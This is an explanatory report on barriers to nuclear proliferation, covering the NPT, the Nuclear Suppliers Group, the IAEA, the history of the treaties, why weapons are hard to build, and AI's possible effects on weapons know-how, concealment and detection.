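# Barriers to nuclear proliferation: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA

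## What keeps nuclear weapons from spreading, and which bodies are involved?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Governments have tried to prevent it since 1945. They rely on the difficulty of producing the explosive material, a treaty under which most states promise not to acquire the weapons, export controls on the equipment, and international inspection. A state may also have its own reasons for not wanting a bomb, such as an ally's protection.

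Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as "nuclear-weapon states". The last column of the table gives each state's position under the treaty.

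| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 (estimate) | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
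| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None announced | 90 | Never joined |

In the early 1960s it was reasonable to expect nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, US President John F. Kennedy (1963) told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 six states had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing a test. North Korea, the ninth state to acquire nuclear weapons, did not test one until 2006.

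Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear powers is a poor baseline for judging what the treaty and the inspectors have achieved, even though there are only nine today. He attached a condition to it ("unless we are successful"), and he was answering a question about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, which he wanted the public and the Senate to support. The ban he obtained that August left underground testing legal, so the condition was at best half met, yet the predicted increase still did not happen. Other barriers may have prevented it, or the forecast may have been too high from the start.

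### The material, and why electricity and bombs share it

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either one starts with natural uranium.

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less. Weapon designers usually want more than 90 per cent, because purer material makes a smaller bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear industries, treats uranium enriched above 20 per cent as directly usable in weapons. That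 threshold is partly a convention, since the fissile-material appendix to Kristensen and Korda cites studies in which uranium enriched to more than 10 per cent could make a practical weapon. Some designs for small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent.

Some of the uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1 per cent of the used fuel from a common type of power reactor. The plutonium cannot be used in a bomb until it is separated from this intensely radioactive mixture by a chemical process called reprocessing. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, while plutonium from used power-reactor fuel typically contains 50 to 60 per cent of that isotope. The same appendix nevertheless classes this "reactor-grade" plutonium as usable, even in a first-generation weapon.

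Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share a fuel cycle, the chain of steps from the mine through the reactor to the waste. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators reconnect the machines and pass the uranium through them again. A state that reprocesses used fuel, even if only to recycle it, ends up with separated plutonium. Experts call equipment, material, software or technology dual-use if it has both civilian and weapons uses. An outsider often cannot tell from the item alone which use the owner intends.

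The problem is worse because a weapons programme needs much less nuclear material than a power industry. One of Pakistan's two military enrichment plants, at Kahuta, has less than 1 per cent of the capacity of the commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, according to the appendix's figures. Any state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant therefore has some capability to make weapon material. Six states without nuclear weapons have significant enrichment plants, not all of them running: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan also owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in France and Britain. North Korea, which has a nuclear arsenal, has about 40 kilograms, plus an unknown amount of enriched uranium.

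Japan and Germany have the technical means to build nuclear weapons, so something else must be holding them back. Governments want electricity from nuclear power, so they cannot simply ban the technology. Somebody has to decide who may run the plants that could make material for weapons, and then check what those plants produce.

### The plan for international ownership

The first serious plan to stop nuclear weapons from spreading went much further than any arrangement that exists now. In 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. A panel led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted the American position, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific guide. *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes the panel's proposal,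 known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly over most of the major areas of atomic energy and own the facilities and materials needed to make a bomb.

The panel favoured ownership over inspection, which would have been much less intrusive, because it doubted that inspectors alone could do the job. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary of the argument, an authority that only policed other people's laboratories would not know enough to recognise new threats as they arose. Ownership also made detection simpler. If only the authority may run enrichment plants, finding one run by a state proves a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what the plant is for, as they would if states could lawfully run them.

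Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, called for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities. He made one large change to the panel's scheme by adding enforcement, which the panel had left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, with a convention banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards.

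Neither side changed its position. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

Historians offer several reasons for the failure. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of work that draws on nuclear history for lessons about artificial intelligence, reports the explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other explanations in the review stress Cold War tension, sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The charge about dominance had substance, because the plan introduced controls in stages and let Washington keep its bombs until it judged the controls adequate.

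Soviet documents suggest that a fairer version of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The Soviet position on inspection did shift that November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have abandoned it. This is only one man's recollection, but it fits the programme's dates and suggests that the long quarrel over the veto was secondary.

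### Promotion, control and the later bargain

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, and the American monopoly was over. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower no longer asked states to surrender their nuclear industries. He proposed instead that states producing nuclear material contribute some of it to a new international agency, which would work something like a bank. According to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*, the agency would be responsible for the material's "impounding, storage and protection" and would put it to use in agriculture, medicine and other peaceful activities.

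The Statute of the IAEA (1956), which came into force on 29 July 1957, still reflects the plan for a bank of nuclear material. A long article on storage requires the agency to shelter members' material from the weather, protect it from theft and seizure, and distribute it so that no one country or region holds too much. The Statute also specifies that "staff" includes guards. The bank never became important because supplier states preferred to deal with their customers directly.

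The agency's two other tasks grew in its place. Under the Statute, the IAEA must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. These tasks, promotion and control, conflict because training and research reactors bring more states closer to being able to make weapons. The usual defence is that the help persuades states to let inspectors in. This has some merit, since the Statute gives the agency no general right of entry. The agency may apply safeguards, its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, to projects that it assists, and otherwise only where the states concerned ask for them.

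The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, supplied the missing obligation. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. One explanation Hatz reports for why governments could agree on this after failing in 1946 is that the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other's weapons, and each saw an advantage in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. The treaty also required much less of them than Baruch had proposed. It left the five existing arsenals in place, so the Soviet Union now benefited from the inequality it had objected to.

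The last of the main barriers to proliferation came after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The leading nuclear exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales.

### Who does what

No single organisation is responsible for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the rules, the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of nuclear material and technology, the IAEA checks compliance, and enforcement falls to the UN Security Council and individual states. These bodies and agreements differ in membership and legal force.

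| Body | Part it plays | Who belongs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Forbids acquisition | 191 states | Binding on its parties |
| NSG | Restricts exports | Supplier governments that have joined | Non-binding guidelines, which members apply through their own laws |
| IAEA | Checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Its own member states, among them India, Pakistan and Israel | Binding agreements with each state under safeguards |
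| UN Security Council | Can order sanctions or authorise force | 15 states, five of them permanent | Can bind every UN member |
| Individual states | Apply sanctions, offer or withdraw protection, sometimes attack | – | Their own law and power |

The differences in membership matter in practice. India has never joined the NPT, yet it belongs to the IAEA and signed a safeguards agreement with it in 2009. That agreement does not cover everything, and India has decided not to open any of its reprocessing plants to the agency's inspectors, according to the appendix to Kristensen and Korda. An NPT member without nuclear weapons could not keep such plants closed to inspectors.

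The treaty has no inspectors or court of its own. Its parties meet every five years to review it. In March 2026, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) warned that another fruitless conference could seriously erode confidence in the treaty. The conference that April and May was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after a dispute over Iran blocked the final compromise, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty's obligations do not depend on these documents and remain in force, but it is harder to know how the three failures affect governments' willingness to honour them.

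Enforcement becomes more difficult when a case moves from the IAEA to the UN Security Council. Each member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, so no state can block a finding alone. However, the Board has little power to punish states, and it refers serious cases to the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and each can use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

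When the UN Security Council does not act, individual states sometimes act on their own. The United States and Israel, which has never joined the NPT, attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. A few weeks before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. By March 2026, the appendix to Kristensen and Korda listed that material as "unsafeguarded".

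## Why is it so hard to make a nuclear weapon?

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which has always been the largest barrier, and an industrial plant to produce it. It needs skilled people to run the plant and turn the material into a weapon, and money to pay for the plant and the people. It also needs several years in which nobody stops the work, so most governments have tried to keep their programmes secret.

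### Where the money went

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, had cost about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the total as follows.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost, millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
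| Hanford | Producing plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Work at other sites | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A back-up for the plutonium reactors | 27 | 1% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made fissile material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that dominates most accounts of the project, received 4 per cent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He argues that Germany failed to build a bomb during the war because it never came close to an industrial programme, even though its physicists were not far behind in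 their understanding.

The dollar figures are a poor guide to what a weapon would cost now. The United States built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as plutonium reactors, because it was in a hurry and nobody knew which method would work. A government that already knows which methods work, and wants only a few bombs, can spend far less. How the spending was divided is more informative, since specialists still generally regard obtaining the fissile material as the hardest step.

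Making the material is also the step that outsiders are most likely to notice. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or require large installations, whereas the final work on a weapon can be hidden in a small laboratory. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the material.

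### What published knowledge is enough for

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began a secret test of how far a country could get towards a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. A National Security Archive (2025) briefing on newly released declassified US records describes this "Nth Country Experiment". American analysts had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France's test in 1960 they began to speak of an unspecified "Nth" country.

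Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, and a third later replaced one of them. They had to design a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs, using only published sources. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members couldn't accidentally give hints through their facial expressions.

The project was planned for one year but took three. At the end, the physicists spent months briefing government agencies without knowing whether their design would have worked. A senior colleague then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

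By 1967, published knowledge was enough for a small team to produce a credible design on paper. Secrecy about weapon design may still slow a programme or keep it from building more advanced weapons, but it cannot be the main barrier. But the Livermore scientist who edited the report on the experiment doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in their field and could use the laboratory's computers.

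More importantly, the physicists built nothing, and they assumed that their imaginary country already had the factories, workshops and plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that the plutonium would be the major expense. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and around $10 million a year. The $60 million was less than a sixth of Hanford's wartime cost, although for a smaller operation.

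### Skill that documents do not convey

Somebody still has to turn a paper design into a working weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from each other. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", because if the designers all retired without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work.

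The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the same evidence more briefly. Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the material, yet Los Alamos needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took even longer to copy the bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original.

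The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Nobody can say how much of the four years it spent building this industry and how much it spent rediscovering what the Americans knew.

Livermore's early history helps separate the difficulty of designing a weapon from that of producing plutonium. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and it did not have to build its own plutonium industry. Its first two test devices still failed, according to *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal. But Livermore was trying to build something completely different from the Los Alamos weapons, so its failures don't prove that copying an existing design is equally hard.

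Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and makes it more expensive, but probably does not stop it. He mentions news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and highly enriched uranium in 1982, and judges that this help did little to speed up Pakistan's work. MacKenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The need for practical skill is therefore a bigger obstacle to building a reliable arsenal than to building a single crude bomb.

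This protection may also be shrinking, because manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of copying DNA. When chemists first developed a technique for it, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. If something similar has happened in precision engineering, making enriched uranium should have become easier too.

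### Slower programmes and easier centrifuges

Later nuclear weapons programmes have taken longer than earlier ones, although they should have been quicker if technology were the main obstacle. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) examined 17 states that had made a definite decision to build a nuclear explosive. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, after an average of about 17 years. Six had given up, and Iran's case was undecided.

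Hymans blames management for the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. Enriching uranium requires many scientists and technicians to do meticulous work for years, and they do it well when political leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, leaders tend to interfere, and they wreck their own programmes without meaning to. According to a review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the book's main contrast is between China and Yugoslavia. Mao wanted the bomb badly but gave a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, the freedom to run the programme properly. Tito ordered his generals to match India after its 1974 test, but they never did.

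The pattern is real but rests on few cases. The 17-year average comes from three programmes: South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. (Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure.) Military force, as well as bad management, contributed to some of the failures. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and Iraq's programme ended with its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

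Hymans's division between earlier and later programmes also complicates his argument, because the later ones faced new obstacles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters began to coordinate their controls a few years later. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and economic resources, and finds each useful but insufficient as an explanation. With 17 cases, it is very hard to separate the effects of these factors from those of management.

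In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argues that technology is no longer a barrier. The basic gas centrifuge, used to enrich uranium, dates from the 1960s, and general engineering has long since advanced beyond it. Kemp thinks nearly all states could build one without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

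His evidence is the history of about 20 national centrifuge programmes, including interviews with their technical directors. He found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many of today's developing countries could arguably reach, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He also thinks a secret centrifuge programme is extremely difficult to detect. If he is right, export controls and inspection are weaker than they look, and governments should mainly address the reasons states want the bomb.

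Kemp and Hymans seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Kemp counts states that learned to build centrifuges, while Hymans measures how long states took to build bombs after deciding to. Hymans lists Brazil as a failure because it abandoned its weapons project, but Brazil went on to build a significant enrichment plant, so technology was evidently not what kept it from a bomb.

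Libya fits Hymans's argument better. It pursued a weapon for 33 years, and a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently offered it a complete production system, but it never came close to building one. In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and says that internal institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

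The most useful evidence would be how long states without foreign help took to secure a reliable supply of enriched uranium after deciding to pursue one. The data on Kemp's 14 countries come closest, but these countries all set out to build centrifuges and may have been more capable than those that never tried. Building a working centrifuge is also only a first step, since a plant has to run large numbers of them for months.

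On balance, Kemp is more convincing about states with competent engineers and a functioning government, where denying equipment will cause a delay at most. Hymans is more convincing about badly governed states, which can have the right equipment for decades and still fail. His findings also suggest that a state's purchases alone are a poor guide to how close it is to a bomb. He argues that exaggerating how close a state is encourages disastrous wars, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

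### Groups without a state

Making fissile material is much harder for a terrorist group than for a state. Even a small state can set aside land, employ hundreds of people for a decade and present some of the work as a civilian energy programme, none of which a group in hiding can do. No terrorist group is known to have made fissile material, and analysts who worry about nuclear terrorism usually accept that only states can. Hymans cites one exception, the political scientist Graham Allison, who thinks terrorists could make it themselves. Allison partly relies on a remark by the thriller writer Tom Clancy, which Hymans does not find persuasive.

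A group that stole enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium would skip the step that consumed most of the Manhattan Project's budget. It would still need rare skills and would have to work without attracting attention, but it would need only one device, which would not have to meet military standards. Robert Selden, one of the physicists in the Livermore experiment, later said a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

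The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1982 that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or 1990s. As far as anyone knows, none has. It is unclear how much of this is due to the difficulty of the task and how much to a lack of serious attempts. In either case, the best defence is to guard existing stocks of fissile material, because a group cannot build a weapon without it, whatever else it learns.

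### Does AI lower the know-how barrier?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have revived the question of how much published knowledge helps a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog argue that these models may replace some of the skilled people such a programme needs. A model trained on the scientific literature can explain it, apply it to a particular problem and guide less experienced staff. AI companies have no commercial interest in weapons, but they want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability also applies to weapons work.

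Allison and Herzog report that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts states will easily bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, because earlier programmes struggled with complex equipment, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions. They reply that AI is different because it is cheap, widely available and already familiar to the people a programme would recruit. They compare this with Ukraine's experience, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations.

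AI would probably help only modestly with designing a weapon on paper, since three good physicists could do that with a library in the 1960s, though it might reduce the need for such good physicists. It could have a larger effect on practical work. An experienced engineer is valuable mainly because she can work out why something has failed. A model that could do this from measurements and photographs would supply part of what MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge, but a weapon would still require fissile material, which the model could not supply.

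How much AI would help a state depends on whether Hymans or Kemp is right. If Kemp is right that most states could already build centrifuges with the engineers they have, AI would change little. It would matter more if Hymans is right that programmes fail because leaders cannot manage large technical workforces, since a programme that needed fewer specialists would be easier to manage. AI would help least where leaders ignore technical advice, whatever its source.

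Some AI developers have started to screen for nuclear questions. From April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American arsenal, tested the AI company Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In 2025 the two announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs, supplied by the NNSA, that could be shared without revealing secrets. They tested it on invented conversations to protect users' privacy. It caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying conversations and flagged no harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall.

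These results are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they seem. If all the mistakes were worrying conversations that the classifier missed, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* (2025) reports a little over 300 test prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. With so few, a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

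The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running, which is better evidence that it works. But Anthropic's account includes no figures on how much an unfiltered model would help a weapons programme, and judging the danger requires them. A filter on a company's own service also does not affect models that a government runs on its own computers.

More recent work has concentrated on other weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an international safety report which found that several leading AI companies had added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) lists cyber, biological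 and chemical attacks as the credible AI-enabled threats, but not nuclear ones. This fits the view that fissile material is the main obstacle, but it is only indirect evidence and concerns terrorists and novices more than governments.

### AI and concealment

A state might also use AI to hide a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help states build weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect the work. AI might help a state plan its facilities and, together with 3D printing, make parts that it would otherwise have to import under export controls. But AI also helps others search satellite images, spot suspicious patterns in trade records and review footage from inspectors' cameras.

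In a simple mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection, concealment has a score, P, which starts at 20, and detection has a score, D, which starts at 50. P − D determines how likely a secret programme is to escape notice. Concealment improves continuously towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional steps because governments tend to upgrade it only after a crisis. In the basic version, the chance that some state starts a secret weapons programme is about 5 per cent a year. In another version, more states are tempted once concealment is far ahead, and the rate can rise to four times that level.

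The table gives the model's chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Normal detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Normal upgrades, more states tempted | Large upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

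In this model, early investment in detection works very well if concealment improves slowly, but hardly at all if it improves very fast. For the fastest case, Allison and Herzog recommend limiting the technology itself, such as by controlling model weights, and doing more to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

The percentages depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the basic version, each later year adds about 0.045 expected undetected programmes, which is the 5 per cent chance of an attempt multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that it escapes notice. With the slowest growth and normal upgrades, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years add 0.17 expected undetected programmes, which gives the 16 per cent in the table.

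In Allison and Herzog's model, concealment was bound to exceed detection because they let concealment rise towards 120, while normal upgrades raise detection only to 59. They present the model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast, and it should be read that way. They assume an answer to the engineering question of whether AI can make an enrichment plant much smaller or harder to see.

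The 5 per cent figure is uncertain too. Allison and Herzog support it partly with the four major secret programmes that have come to light since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The Iraqi and North Korean programmes began before 1991, and excluding them gives a rate of about 6 per cent a year. But this rate counts only discovered programmes. If any state has kept a programme hidden, the true rate is higher, and detection is already worse than the model assumes.

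## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and why did states accept it?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass nuclear weapons on, and all other members promise not to acquire them. The treaty has eleven short articles, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) reproduces on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Most of the disputes concern six of these articles and are usually about something the drafters left open.

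| Article | Who it binds | Duty or right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them | What counts as "control" |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them | When preparation becomes "manufacture" |
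| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states as users, all members as suppliers | To accept safeguards, and to export only where safeguards apply | How inspectors should look for hidden activity |
| IV | All members | A right to peaceful nuclear energy | Whether this includes enrichment and reprocessing |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Any deadline or required result |
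| X | All members | A right to withdraw on three months' notice | What happens to technology acquired as a member |

### What the articles require

A nuclear-weapon state may not transfer a bomb to any recipient, even another nuclear-weapon state. The ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons, so the United States can lawfully help Britain with warhead design. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so a state that has enriched uranium and studied detonators but assembled nothing can argue that it has not broken Article II.

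Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. The treaty bans nuclear explosive devices but not military reactors, so a state may use nuclear material to power a submarine. The required safeguards don't cover that material because they apply only to peaceful activities. Article III also bars every member from supplying a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless safeguards cover the material.

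A state that wants to leave the treaty must notify all the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance. It must explain which "extraordinary events", related to the subject of the treaty, have endangered its supreme interests, but it judges this for itself. The notice period gives other governments time to negotiate or threaten, but the treaty gives them no power to block the withdrawal.

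The right to withdraw creates a legal route to a bomb. A member could build an enrichment plant under inspection, give three months' notice of withdrawal, and turn the plant to weapons work when the notice period ends. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, although Iranian politicians have debated withdrawing too.

Amending the treaty to close such gaps is nearly impossible. A majority of all members would have to agree, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

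### The bargain and its extension

The treaty is usually described as an exchange in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. The exchange was uneven from the start, because states without the weapons accepted an immediate, inspected ban while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate, with no deadline or inspections. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, but no state has to sell any particular item.

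The states giving up the weapons gained some leverage. The technologically advanced ones wanted regular reviews because Article VI set no time limit, according to the European Leadership Network (2021). The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

That decision was due in 1995. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made indefinite and unconditional extension a major goal of their foreign policy, according to a report by the Acronym Institute. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted firmer commitments on disarmament. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how these states used the nuclear powers' eagerness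 for an extension as leverage.

On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, since a majority clearly existed. In return, it adopted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. These were political commitments and did not change the treaty's text. The non-nuclear states gave up their strongest leverage, which was the threat to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

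India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear programme. Because of the 1967 cut-off, the other three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states and would have to give up their arsenals. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991. The UN's count of 191 members still includes North Korea, whose status the other members have never settled.

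### Why states joined

Most members could not have built a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. States such as West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden had the industry to build one, so their decision to join is harder to explain.

One explanation is mutual security. A government that is unsure of its neighbour's intentions has a reason to start a weapons programme, which alarms the neighbour. A shared promise, backed by inspection, can prevent this. But mutual security does not explain Egypt's decision well, because Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 although Israel had stayed out. Egypt signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States the same year, so access to technology is a more likely reason.

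Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, put more weight on the superpowers. In their account, Washington and Moscow had seen how badly an ally with new nuclear weapons could disrupt an alliance, after France went its own way in NATO and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union. The superpowers therefore colluded, like firms in a cartel, to coerce states that would not comply. This let them share the burden, and neither had to fear that the other would exploit its restraint. Coercing every state would have been too great a burden, however, so most had to comply willingly as part of a bargain.

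Hal Brands, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), links this to mutual security, since a state is more willing to give up the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one. Another reviewer, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He attributes the cooperation more to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

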